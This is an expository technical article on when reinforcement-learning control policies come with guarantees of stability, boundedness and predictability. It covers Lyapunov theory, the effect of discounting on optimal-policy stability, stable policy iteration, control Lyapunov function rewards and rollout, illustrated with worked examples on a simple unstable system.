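# Stability and predictability guarantees for control policies trained by reinforcement learning

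## What it means for a trained policy to be stable, bounded and predictable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. Researchers have trained policies that race drones, steer four-legged robots and swing a pole upright on a moving cart.

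In control theory, the older mathematical study of how to steer a system over time, the first requirement is stability. A system is stable, roughly, if it settles where its designers want it and returns there after a push. A stability guarantee is a proof that this will happen. A trained policy usually comes with a score instead, which is an average over the situations that came up in training or testing. The score can be excellent even if the system becomes unstable when started from a state that nobody tested.

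### The closed loop and its cost

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For the cart and pole these are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The action is whatever the policy can set, here a push to the left or the right. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. With x for the state, u for the action, f for the dynamics and π for the policy,

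x_next = f(x, u), where u = π(x).

Control engineers call the policy π a controller, and in current work it is often a neural network. Substituting it into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x_next = f(x, π(x)), in which the next state depends only on the current one. Stability is a property of the closed loop, not of the network alone, so the same weights that balance one pole may drop a heavier one.

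Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the lowest expected total cost,

J = E[ c(x_0, u_0) + γ c(x_1, u_1) + γ² c(x_2, u_2) + … ].

Here c is the cost of one step, E is the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less. The AI literature mostly maximises a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives a cart-and-pole example in which the reward is highest when the pole is upright and turning slowly and the cart is near the middle of its track. Many training algorithms run the policy repeatedly, estimate from those runs how J changes with the network's weights, and adjust the weights to lower J.

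J has no term for convergence. *KCRL* (2022), a paper on training under an explicit stability constraint, points out that stability is at best a side effect in the usual formulation. A loop that diverges tends to accumulate cost, so the search tends to avoid it.

A policy can score better than another and still be unstable, even in a system whose state is a single number. Suppose the state follows x_next = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step and no limit on the size of u. With u = 0, the state doubles at every step, so a deviation of 1 grows to 1,024 after ten steps. With u = -1.5x, the state halves at every step, and the same deviation shrinks below 0.001. Over one step, however, the first policy has a cost of x² and the second has a cost of x² + 2.25x² = 3.25x², so a one-step score ranks the unstable policy higher. Over two steps, the stable policy has the lower cost, about 4.06x² against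 5x². Heavy discounting can cause the same problem. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a linear system for which even the optimal policy is unstable at some discount factors.

This gap between the two fields is long-standing. Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for control*, traced it to a difference in aims, with AI researchers focusing on performance under a reward they are free to choose, while control engineers base their objectives on stability. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, still find a split between a culture of benchmarks and one of certificates. A certificate is a function or set whose checked properties prove something about the closed loop.

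### Stability, boundedness and invariance

An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop does not leave once it is there:

f(x_e, π(x_e)) = x_e.

In the doubling system, 0 is an equilibrium under both policies, since 2·0 + 0 = 0. A state can be an equilibrium without being stable, like a pencil standing on its tip. The remaining definitions place the equilibrium at 0 and use x_k for the state after k steps and |x| for the distance from 0.

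Asymptotic stability requires that states which start near the equilibrium stay near it and also converge to it. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, put the requirement in the standard form: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

|x_0| < δ implies |x_k| < ε for all k, and x_k → 0.

The definition requires the state to stay near the equilibrium as well as return to it, because a control loop could otherwise send the state far away before bringing it back. A drone hovering beside a wall could hit the wall on the way.

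How near is near enough? The region of attraction answers that. It is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges:

R = { x_0 : x_k → 0 as k → ∞ }.

Under u = -1.5x, the region of attraction is the whole number line, so the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. Limits on the action shrink the region. If |u| could not exceed 1, no policy could recover a state above 1, because even the strongest opposing action, u = -1, gives a next state of 2x - 1, which is larger than x. Real motors have such limits, so for an unstable machine a local guarantee is often the strongest one possible.

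Boundedness is weaker than convergence. It requires only that some finite number M exists with

|x_k| ≤ M for all k.

The policy u = -3x turns the doubling system into x_next = -x, so a state that starts at 1 flips between 1 and -1 forever. It stays bounded but never settles. Sometimes boundedness is a more sensible goal than settling. The running example in Vernade and colleagues is the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot whose task is to run as far as it can. Its joints should stay within limits, but coming to rest would be a failure.

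An invariant set supplies a concrete bound. It is a set S that the closed loop never leaves once inside:

x ∈ S implies f(x, π(x)) ∈ S.

Under u = -1.5x, every state in the interval from -1 to 1 moves in one step into the interval from -0.5 to 0.5, so the interval from -1 to 1 is invariant. Checking one step is enough to show that the state never leaves it, because the same argument applies at every later step.

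All of this supposes that nothing disturbs the system. Input-to-state stability drops that supposition. Let w be a disturbance that enters the dynamics at every step. The loop is input-to-state stable if the influence of the starting state fades and the lasting error depends only on how large the disturbances are:

|x_k| ≤ β(|x_0|, k) + g(largest |w| so far),

where β falls to zero as k grows, and g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. For x_next = 0.5x + w the bound is 0.5^k·|x_0| + 2·(largest |w|), since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Gusts of at most 0.1 therefore leave the state within 0.2 of its target in the long run. Schoellig and colleagues count the error of the dynamics model as part of w, which is what makes this notion useful for models learned from data.

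### Lyapunov's theorem

Checking convergence by simulation would take infinitely many trajectories, each infinitely long. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around this in the 1890s. Look for a continuous function V, a kind of energy, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else nearby. If

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0

in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If V merely never rises, the equilibrium is stable but the state need not converge. The inequality involves a single step, and that is the whole attraction: a condition on states replaces a condition on trajectories.

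V can fall at every step without approaching zero, just as the sequence 1 + 1/k keeps falling but never gets below 1. Bof and colleagues rule this out by contradiction when the dynamics are a continuous function of the state. Suppose V levelled off at some value c > 0. Because V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, the state would have to keep some minimum distance from the equilibrium. It also could not move arbitrarily far away, since V never rises. The state would therefore stay in a closed, bounded ring around the equilibrium. On that ring the drop in V per step is continuous and always positive, so it has a smallest value d > 0. Every step then lowers V by at least d, and after finitely many steps V is below c, which contradicts the assumption. V must therefore go to zero, and the state must approach the equilibrium.

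For the doubling system under u = -1.5x, we can use V = x², which is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere. After one step V equals (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a drop of 0.75x², which is positive for every x except 0. V also grows without limit as |x| does, which is the extra condition Bof and colleagues require for a global result, so the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. With u = 0, V quadruples at each step. For a general policy u = -ax, the new value is (2 - a)²x², which is smaller than x² exactly when a lies between 1 and 3. At a = 3, the flipping policy, V stays constant.

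With nonlinear dynamics, the inequality typically holds only in some region. A state inside that region can have a lower V at the next step and still land outside it, where the inequality has not been checked. For this reason, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on software that checks such inequalities for neural networks, states the theorem for an invariant set. In practice, one picks a box around the equilibrium, takes the states in it with V below some level ρ, and verifies that from each of them V falls by at least a fixed fraction and the next state is still in the box. The set of these states is then invariant and lies entirely within the region of attraction, which may be larger.

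For any asymptotically stable linear closed loop, a quadratic V exists, and solving a linear matrix equation produces it. For nonlinear loops, Vernade and colleagues describe constructing V as hard work that takes skill and experience, and as the subject of thousands of papers in adaptive control alone. If a candidate V rises somewhere, that doesn't prove the loop is unstable, because the candidate may have been a poor choice.

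### Stable training and safe behaviour

Papers on reinforcement learning use "stable" for two unrelated things, sometimes in the same abstract. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) refers to "stable learning" and, two sentences later, to a "stability certificate". Training is stable if the weights and the score settle as learning proceeds, whereas a policy is stable if its closed loop settles over time. Suppose a training run on the doubling system moves the gain a in u = -ax through 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The training has converged, but the final policy gives x_next = 1.1x, so any nonzero x grows without bound.

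Erratic training can also produce a stable policy. In the cart-and-pole experiment of Schoellig and colleagues, the score fluctuates during training and sometimes gets worse, partly because the algorithm takes random actions to explore, but the final policy still balances the pole. The one real link between the two meanings of stability is that a policy that becomes unstable partway through training can halt the run, as *KCRL* notes, and on hardware it can break the machine. Some guarantees therefore cover every policy tried during learning, while others cover only the final one.

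In control engineering, safety means that the state and the action stay within stated limits at all times. Neither safety nor stability implies the other. Under u = -2.9x, the doubling system follows x_next = -0.9x and converges, but if it starts at 2, its first step takes it to -1.8, which violates a limit of x ≥ -1. The flipping policy u = -3x keeps the state within |x| ≤ 1 from any nonzero start in that range, but the state never settles.

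A policy that respects the limits now may still violate them later. With |u| ≤ 1 again and the limit |x| ≤ 3, the state 2 is allowed. The best available action leads to 3, which is still allowed, but the best action from there leads to 5. The violation was already unavoidable at 2, two steps before it occurred. Safety proofs therefore rely on invariant sets, which are sets of states that the loop cannot leave once it is inside. Lyapunov functions are the standard tool for proving stability. Barrier functions are the corresponding tool for safety, and they mark out a safe set and show that it is invariant. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) covers learning methods built on both. Safety filters, which correct a policy's actions at run time, also use invariant sets.

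### Three senses of "predictable"

A closed loop is predictable, in one sense, if we can bound where its state will go. To find the bound, we compute the reachable set, which contains all the states the loop can be in at a given time from a given set of starting states. For starting states between -1 and 1, the halving policy reaches exactly the interval from -0.5^k to 0.5^k after k steps. An unstable loop can also have a bound at every finite time. With no control, the reachable set from the same starting states is the interval from -2^k to 2^k, which grows without limit as k increases.

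Low sensitivity is a stronger demand. Two trajectories that start close together should remain close, or better, draw together. Contraction is the strict version, with some ρ < 1 for which

|f(x, π(x)) - f(y, π(y))| ≤ ρ·|x - y|.

The halving policy satisfies this condition with ρ = 0.5. With u = 0, a measurement error of 0.001 in the starting state grows to more than 1 within ten steps. Control theory and the study of chaos have several ways to measure this growth.

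In the everyday sense, a policy is predictable if an observer can forecast what it will do. This depends on the observer's knowledge as much as on the loop, and the theorems above do not cover it. For example, a policy for the doubling system might use u = -1.2x in some states and u = -2.8x in others, with a large network determining which. The next state is then 0.8x or -0.8x. Either way, |x| shrinks by a fifth at every step, so the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable and the bound on |x| is exact. Yet an observer who does not know the network's rule cannot tell which side of zero the state will be on next. Where the rule switches, two almost identical states move to opposite sides of zero, so the loop is not a contraction either. A stability proof for a neural policy should not make anyone more confident that they can predict its individual actions.

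### What a guarantee has to name

A guarantee about a trained policy specifies a property, a set of starting states, a dynamics model, and a level of confidence. In *Hyperlyve* (2026), on certifying neural networks as Lyapunov functions, the property is asymptotic stability of the origin, and the starting states form a closed, bounded region with flat sides that contains the origin. The model is a known, smooth set of equations with a single equilibrium at the origin, and the guarantee has the confidence of a mathematical proof. The guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) has a different level of confidence, because it comes from a finite sample of data and holds with a stated probability.

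A guarantee sounds stronger than it is when part of it is left out. For the doubling system, the complete statement is that under u = -1.5x the origin is asymptotically stable from every starting state, with certainty, if x_next = 2x + u holds exactly. If the true factor is 2.6 instead of 2, the closed loop becomes x_next = 1.1x, and the state grows without bound from any nonzero start. The proof is still correct, but it assumed a factor of 2. In this example it is easy to calculate that the policy works for any true factor between 0.5 and 2.5. The tolerable model error must also be found for a neural policy on a robot, where it takes more work to calculate.

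The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues reviews ten years of conference sessions on learning-based control. It compares ten families of methods by what they learn, what they assume and what closed-loop guarantees they can provide. The table below condenses six rows of that comparison. A Gaussian process, in the second row, is a statistical model that gives an error bar with each prediction.

| Method family | Knowledge it presupposes | Closed-loop guarantees |
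|---|---|---|
| Linear regression for a dynamics model | Linear structure or fixed basis functions | Robust stability; limits respected, in the worst case or with a stated probability |
| Gaussian process for a dynamics model | Prior mean, kernel and noise model | Limits respected with a stated probability; stability by way of robust invariant sets |
| Feedback gain computed directly from data | A linear system, or known basis functions for a nonlinear one | Stability, also under noise; computable regions of attraction |
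| Automatic tuning of a fixed controller | The controller's structure | Inherited from that structure |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Reward, states and actions; optionally some structure in the model | Safety through Lyapunov functions, barrier functions, safety filters or soft constraints |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | Reward, states and actions | "None intrinsic" |

Schoellig and colleagues offer the entries as representative examples, so an empty-looking cell does not show that a guarantee is impossible. But the last row closely fits the four parts of a guarantee, because model-free reinforcement learning works without a dynamics model and a proof needs some assumption about the dynamics. Gill and Constantiescu likewise write that traditional reinforcement learning cannot provide stability guarantees, and in 2018 Buşoniu and colleagues called the stability of reinforcement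 learning largely an open question.

"None intrinsic" means that the training method itself provides no guarantee, though the resulting policy may still be stable. The policies that race drones evidently keep them in the air, and training would have discarded most policies whose control loops diverge because they would have scored badly. Even in the row for model-based reinforcement learning, the learned model mainly reduces the data needed for training, and the safety comes from the Lyapunov function, barrier function or filter that an engineer adds to it.

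## When the optimal policy is stable, and when discounting makes it unstable

A training run that worked perfectly would return the optimal policy, the one with the lowest total cost from every starting state. Even this policy can be unstable. Rudolf Kalman, who solved the optimal control problem for linear systems with quadratic costs, complained that engineers "tacitly and incorrectly" assumed that optimal policies were stable (quoted in Granzotto, 2019, *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees*). For given dynamics, stability depends on which deviations the cost penalises and on how much the discount factor reduces the weight of future costs.

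### The undiscounted case

The value function V(x) is the total future cost from state x. Under the optimal policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(x) = min over u of [ c(x, u) + γ V(f(x, u)) ],

which splits the total into the cost of the present step and the discounted cost of everything after it. The optimal policy picks the action that attains the minimum.

Without discounting, γ = 1, and the equation rearranges to

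V(x_next) = V(x) - c(x, π(x)).

Each step reduces the remaining cost V by the cost c of that step, so if c is positive at every state except the equilibrium, V falls until the state arrives there. V is also positive away from the equilibrium, because it is at least as large as the cost of the present step, and it is zero at the equilibrium if staying there costs nothing. The optimal value function V is therefore a Lyapunov function, provided that it is finite and continuous. It is finite as long as some policy, known or not, brings the state to the equilibrium at a finite total cost.

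Without the condition on c, the optimal policy can be unstable. *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with the system x_next = 2x + u and c = u², which penalizes only the action. Choosing u = 0 keeps c at zero from every state, so it is optimal, and any nonzero state doubles at every step. Limits on the state can make up for the missing penalty. If |x| may not exceed 1, u = 0 eventually breaks the limit from every nonzero start, and the optimal policy instead gives x_next = x/(2γ), which is stable for γ above 0.5.

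Control theorists usually weaken the condition on c to detectability, which allows a deviation to go unpenalised for a while, as long as it cannot persist without affecting the cost. For linear systems with quadratic costs and no discounting, Granzotto gives a standard version of this condition under which the optimal loop converges exponentially from every starting state.

### How discounting breaks the argument

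Discounting is still useful because it can keep a sum finite that would otherwise diverge, and because it speeds up computation. Value iteration, for example, starts from a guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. For costs between 0 and some maximum, Granzotto proves a bound on the remaining error that is multiplied by γ at each iteration. Reducing that bound tenfold takes two iterations at γ = 0.2 and about 230 at γ = 0.99.

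With γ below 1, the Bellman equation gives V(x_next) = [V(x) - c]/γ, where c is the cost of the step the policy takes. Subtracting V(x) from both sides leaves

V(x_next) - V(x) = [ (1 - γ)V(x) - c ]/γ.

The term (1 - γ)V(x) is new, and it is positive. V now falls only at states where c > (1 - γ)V(x), or equivalently where

V(x) < c/(1 - γ).

The right-hand side is the total discounted cost if every future step had the same cost as the present one, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 - γ). V therefore decreases wherever the actual discounted future cost is lower than this total. A policy under which costs grow can violate this condition and still be optimal if the discount factor shrinks the later costs fast enough.

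### The threshold for the doubling system

With c = x² + u², everything can be worked out by hand. Try V(x) = p·x², and write q = γp. The optimal action minimises u² + q(2x + u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

u = -2q/(1 + q)·x, so x_next = 2/(1 + q)·x.

Putting this action back into the Bellman equation gives p = 1 + 4q/(1 + q), or

q² + (1 - 5γ)q - γ = 0.

The loop is stable exactly when q exceeds 1, and q equals 1 at γ = 1/3. This example is from *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017).

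| Discount factor γ | Optimal policy | Closed loop | Total cost V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | u = -0.62x | x_next = 1.38x | 2.24x² |
| 1/3 | u = -x | x_next = x | 3x² |
| 0.75 | u = -1.5x | x_next = 0.5x | 4x² |
| 0.99 | u = -1.61x | x_next = 0.39x | 4.23x² |
| 1 | u = -1.62x | x_next = 0.38x | 4.24x² |

At γ = 0.2 the state grows by 38% per step, so its square nearly doubles, but each step counts only a fifth as much as the one before. The discounted total is therefore finite. It is 2.24x², well below the 3.42x² for the halving policy u = -1.5x. A better optimiser would not help, because the unstable policy is optimal for this discounted objective.

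For linear systems with several states, x_next = Ax + Bu and a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the value function is xᵀPx. The matrix P solves the discounted Riccati equation, which de Brusse and colleagues give as

P = γAᵀPA - γ²AᵀPB(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q.

Their optimal policy is u = Kx with K = -γ(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) omits some of the discount factors from this formula, but its formula for the doubling system is correct. The standard theory guarantees stability only for √γ·(A + BK), not for the actual closed loop A + BK. At γ = 0.2, that allows the state to grow by a factor of up to 2.24 per step. Random noise with zero mean does not change the threshold, because it adds a constant to the value function and leaves K unchanged, as *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017) derives.

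### Certifying stability from the value function

Anyone who knows A, B and K can check stability by computing the eigenvalues of A + BK, and needs no other test. Tests based on the value function are useful when a learning algorithm has estimated V and the dynamics are nonlinear or partly unknown.

Gaitsgory and colleagues prove such a test for nonlinear systems. The optimal loop is asymptotically stable if the cost grows with the distance from the equilibrium and there is some C below 1/(1 - γ) such that, for every x, V(x) is at most C times the smallest possible cost of a step from x. Any known policy gives an upper bound on V, so they can bound C without solving the Bellman equation. In the doubling system, the halving policy has a cost of 3.25x² at the first step, and each later step has a quarter of the cost of the one before, for a discounted total of 3.25x²/(1 - 0.25γ). The smallest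 possible cost of a step is x². The optimal policy is therefore stable if 3.25/(1 - 0.25γ) < 1/(1 - γ), which holds for γ above 0.75.

The method of Postoyan and colleagues adds to the value function a quadratic term found by solving matrix inequalities. Long and colleagues report that, for the doubling system, this method certifies stability only for discount factors above 0.809. The loop is actually stable for all discount factors above 1/3. The gap comes from the test used, since in one dimension x² is a Lyapunov function whenever the loop is stable. The test replaces the discounted value function with the larger undiscounted one, 4.24x², counts only the x² term in the cost of a step, and ignores a factor of 1/γ in front of that cost. This gives the condition γ > 4.24/5.24 = 0.809. Long and colleagues instead see the gap as a sign of the limits of classical Lyapunov analysis, and turn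 to functions that need to decrease only on average over several steps.

The main theorem of Postoyan and colleagues extends beyond this example to nonlinear systems that satisfy controllability and detectability conditions. It guarantees semiglobal practical stability, which means that for any large set of starting states and any small ball around the target, the optimal policy brings the state from the set into the ball if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to random dynamics in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. They prove recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target but may leave it in between.

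Stability can be lost as γ falls and then return at still lower values. In a two-dimensional example from de Brusse and colleagues, the optimal loop is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12. The system is barely stable without control, since the eigenvalues of A are 0.97 and -0.97. At γ = 0 the optimal policy does nothing, because actions are penalized and later states don't count. Slightly larger discount factors make it worthwhile to act on the next few states, and these small corrections push an eigenvalue past 1. The loop becomes stable again only when the policy takes more of the future into account.

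de Brusse and colleagues compare three tests on this example. They differ in how much of the dynamics they require.

| Condition for stability | Needs, besides cost, V and policy | Doubling system | Two-dimensional example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KᵀRK + Q - (1 - γ)P is positive definite | Nothing | γ > 1/3 | 0.97 to 1 |
| γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q - (1 - γ)P is positive definite | B | γ > 1/3 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Some quadratic correction turns V into a Lyapunov function | A and B | γ > 1/3 | below 0.02, and above 0.12 |

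The condition in the top row is the inequality c > (1 - γ)V(x) in matrix form. It requires V itself to be a Lyapunov function, and in two dimensions this misses almost all of the stable range. The new condition in the middle row comes from a proof by contradiction, which shows that an eigenvalue of size 1 or more would be incompatible with the Riccati equation. The correction in the last row may be negative in some directions. This makes the test exact, but only because it amounts to finding a Lyapunov function for the closed loop from scratch, with full knowledge of the dynamics.

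The loss is sometimes smaller. In another two-dimensional system, from Gaitsgory and colleagues, the optimal loop is stable for γ from about 0.312 upwards, and V is a Lyapunov function from about 0.334 upwards. Between these thresholds, for instance at γ = 0.334, V rises from some states even though the loop converges.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration reaches the optimal policy by repeatedly computing the value function V of the current policy and then choosing, at each state, the action that minimises c(x, u) + γV(f(x, u)). The cost never rises from one policy to the next, but an improvement step can turn a stable policy into an unstable one. At γ = 0.2, the halving policy has a cost of 3.42x². One improvement step replaces it with u = -0.81x, which lowers the cost to 2.31x² but makes the closed loop x_next = 1.19x, so any nonzero state grows at every step.

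de Brusse and colleagues change the improvement step so that this cannot happen. Their algorithm mixes the new gain with the old one,

K_j = α·K_new + (1 - α)·K_(j-1),

and chooses α between 0 and 1 so that the loop stays stable. A suitable α always exists, because eigenvalues change continuously with the gain and a small enough step from a stable policy is still stable. They also prove that every such mixture costs no more than the previous policy. In the doubling system, α = 0.5 gives u = -1.16x, with x_next = 0.84x and a cost of 2.72x².

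Repeating this step gradually moves the policy towards u = -x and the cost towards 2.5x², about 12% above that of the unstable optimum. At u = -x, however, the state no longer moves. This example has no best stable policy, because the cost keeps falling as convergence slows, so a designer who wants a stability margin has to stop early. In the two-dimensional example at γ = 0.1, the algorithm came close to the optimal cost matrix within 40 iterations, and a difference of about 0.001 remained after 100. Stability can add even less to the cost. In the same example, a separate optimisation searched for a stabilising gain close to the optimal one, and the resulting cost from a test state stayed within 0.1% of the optimum at every discount factor.

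The algorithm needs a stable policy to start from. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues, 2024) shows that discounting can remove this requirement for ordinary policy iteration on nonlinear systems with a fixed discount factor γ. The starting policy only needs a finite discounted cost. If γ is also large enough for the optimal policy to pass a stability test, every policy after a computable number of iterations is stable in the practical sense described above. Under stronger assumptions, the system converges exponentially from every starting state. The proof shows that after i iterations the excess cost is at most γ^i times the starting policy's excess cost at the state the optimal policy would reach in i steps. That state approaches the target as i grows, because the optimal policy is stable. Older bounds did not use stability,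 and they grow without bound as γ approaches 1.

For the doubling system, the paper's stability test requires γ above 0.764. With γ = 0.8, the starting policy u = -0.9x makes the state grow by 10% per step. Its discounted cost is large, 56.6x², but finite, because 0.8·1.1² = 0.968 is below 1. One improvement step gives u = -1.96x and x_next = 0.04x, which is already stable. The paper's formula guarantees exponential stability only after 22 iterations, so it is conservative in this case. In the paper's nonlinear example, a three-state system called the nonholonomic integrator, the starting policy is also unstable, and the formula gives 20 iterations at γ = 0.86. The guarantee assumes that every evaluation and minimisation is exact at all states.

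### Rewards built from a control Lyapunov function

All of these results take the cost as given and identify the discount factors for which the optimal policy is stable. The cost can also be designed so that the optimal policy is stable for every discount factor. This is done with a control Lyapunov function L, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and which some available action can always reduce by a fixed fraction. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, it is not tied to a particular policy. *CLF-RL* (2025) builds such a function into the reward for training walking robots, and *Chasing Stability* (2025) applies the method to humanoid running. Many actions can reduce L by the required fraction at a given state, and the reward leaves the policy free to choose among them.

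Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, supply the proof of stability. In discrete time, the cost of a step is

c = β·L(x) + ρ·max(0, L(x_next) - (1 - λ)L(x)),

so the policy pays for being away from the target, and pays extra if L falls by less than the fraction λ. Suppose some policy μ, which need not be optimal, always achieves that decrease. Under μ the extra charge is zero and L shrinks at least as fast as (1 - λ)^k, so the optimal value function satisfies

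V(x) ≤ βL(x)·[1 + γ(1 - λ) + γ²(1 - λ)² + …] = βL(x)/(1 - γ(1 - λ)).

The step cost c is at least βL(x), and hence at least (1 - γ(1 - λ))·V(x). Putting this into the Bellman equation gives

γV(x_next) = V(x) - c ≤ γ(1 - λ)V(x),

and dividing by γ leaves V(x_next) ≤ (1 - λ)V(x). The value function falls by the fraction λ at every step, for every discount factor between 0 and 1. Together with quadratic bounds on L, this proves that the optimal policy converges exponentially from some region around the target.

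This proof also works with ρ = 0, so it doesn't need the extra term that ρ weights. It relies on the cost being proportional to a control Lyapunov function and on actions adding no cost. In the doubling system with L = x² and unlimited actions, the optimal policy is u = -2x, which reaches the target in one step whether γ is 0.2 or 0.99.

Robot training does charge for actions, to avoid violent motion, and it reshapes the reward to suit the learning algorithm. Olkin and colleagues therefore also analyse the reward used in practice, which pays β·exp(-L/σ²), caps the extra charge and subtracts a multiple of |u|². A threshold returns. Their condition can be rearranged to

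γ > (1 - r)/(1 - r(1 - λ)),

where r lies between 0 and 1 and falls as actions become more expensive or as the exponential flattens out far from the target. Near the target of the doubling system, with weights that make the state cost x² and the action cost u², and with the halving policy as μ, r is 1/3.25 and the threshold is 0.75. That matches the bound from the test of Gaitsgory and colleagues, as it should, since the two arguments compare the same quantities. The gain from the control Lyapunov function is thus largest when actions cost little.

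Olkin and colleagues trained a policy for a double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, and its trajectories from 2,000 sampled starting states stayed within the theoretical bound. They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, and its state converged from standing to the intended gait. The theorem does not cover this hardware experiment, because it assumes continuous dynamics and a single target state, whereas a gait is a repeating orbit and each foot impact changes the velocities abruptly. They leave extending the theorem to orbits and impacts for future work. *CLF-RL* cites earlier results in which fast enough convergence between impacts outweighs the effect of the impacts, but nobody has shown that the trained policy converges that fast.

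### Near-optimal policies and rewards without a target

Training returns an approximately optimal policy, which can be unstable even when its cost is close to the optimum. At γ = 0.4, the optimal policy for the doubling system is u = -1.13x, which gives x_next = 0.87x. The policy u = -0.95x has a cost only 4% higher, but it gives x_next = 1.05x, which is unstable. A near-optimal policy is much less likely to be unstable when the discount factor is near 1. At γ = 0.99, every unstable policy of the form u = -ax has a cost of at least 200x², compared with 4.23x² for the optimum. A high score is therefore better evidence of stability when the discount factor is high, at least where the cost penalises every deviation and the score covers all the relevant starting states.

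Olkin and colleagues measure closeness in the actions instead. If the trained policy's action differs from the optimal one by at most d at every state, they treat the difference as a disturbance, and the closed loop is input-to-state stable. This result is hard to use for a neural network because d is a worst case over all states and the optimal policy is unknown. *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration* (Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues, 2019) studies approximation in the value function. Planning a few steps ahead at run time can also reduce the effect of errors in the value function.

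Many rewards also do not penalise deviation in the way the theorems require. One common form that does, described by Granzotto from the reinforcement learning literature, is a cost of 1 outside a target set and 0 inside it. If the system can reach the set in N steps and stay there, V is (1 - γ^N)/(1 - γ), which is below 1/(1 - γ), so V falls at every step outside the set whatever the discount factor. By contrast, if the reward is one point for every step on which a pole has not fallen, a policy that holds the pole still and one that swings it from side to side forever are both optimal, so an optimal policy need not settle. The theorems do not apply to tasks like the Half-Cheetah's, which have no target state.

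## Planning ahead at run time with a learned value function

Training usually leaves an approximate value function, and a policy that relies on it directly inherits its errors. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a way to correct some of them while the system runs. Before deployment, a training algorithm produces an approximate value function W. At run time, a second algorithm uses a dynamics model to search for the N actions that minimise

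c(x_0, u_0) + γc(x_1, u_1) + … + γ^(N-1)·c(x_(N-1), u_(N-1)) + γ^N·W(x_N).

The controller applies the first action, observes the new state and searches again. N is the length of the lookahead, and W is the terminal value, which stands in for all the cost beyond the lookahead.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has this form. It trains a neural network to score positions and propose moves by playing against itself. During a game, it searches many moves ahead and uses the network to score the positions it reaches at the end of the search. According to Bertsekas, it plays much better this way than it would by just making the moves the network proposes. Model predictive control does the same calculation with a physical state in place of a board position, usually with γ = 1. The chemical industry was using it by the 1970s, long before anyone trained W from data.

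Bertsekas concludes that the search at run time matters more than the training. That may depend on the network, since he also cites a chess program that reached grandmaster level by looking only one move ahead with a 270-million-parameter network. AlphaZero's success is not evidence about stability, because chess has no equilibrium to return to and its rules are an exact dynamics model.

### Rollout from a stable policy

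Take one-step lookahead without discounting. Bertsekas's condition on the terminal value is that W is finite and nonnegative and that, at every state,

W(x) ≥ min over u of [ c(x, u) + W(f(x, u)) ].

The lookahead policy picks the action that attains the minimum, so W(x_next) ≤ W(x) - c. Adding this up over k steps cancels the intermediate values of W and leaves

c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(k-1) ≤ W(x_0) - W(x_k) ≤ W(x_0).

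The total cost is therefore finite and at most W(x_0). If the step cost grows with the distance from the target, the state must converge to the target. If W is also continuous and zero at the target, it is a Lyapunov function for the lookahead policy.

Rollout is a simple way to obtain such a W. It starts from any stable policy π, the base policy, and uses that policy's own value function V_π as the terminal value. By the Bellman equation for a fixed policy,

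V_π(x) = c(x, π(x)) + V_π(f(x, π(x))).

The right-hand side is the bracketed expression in Bertsekas's condition, evaluated at the action π(x). The minimum of that expression over all actions cannot be larger, so the condition holds. Rollout from a stable policy is therefore stable, and its cost from any state is no higher than the base policy's. Both properties also hold with longer lookahead, because each extra step of planning replaces W with a function that is no larger at any state and still satisfies the inequality.

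In the doubling system, the halving policy u = -1.5x has the value function 3.25x²/(1 - 0.25) = 4.333x². Minimising u² + 4.333(2x + u)² gives u = -1.625x and x_next = 0.375x. Applying this control at every step has a total cost of 4.2364x², compared with the optimum of 4.2361x², so a single step of rollout removes 99.7% of the halving policy's excess cost.

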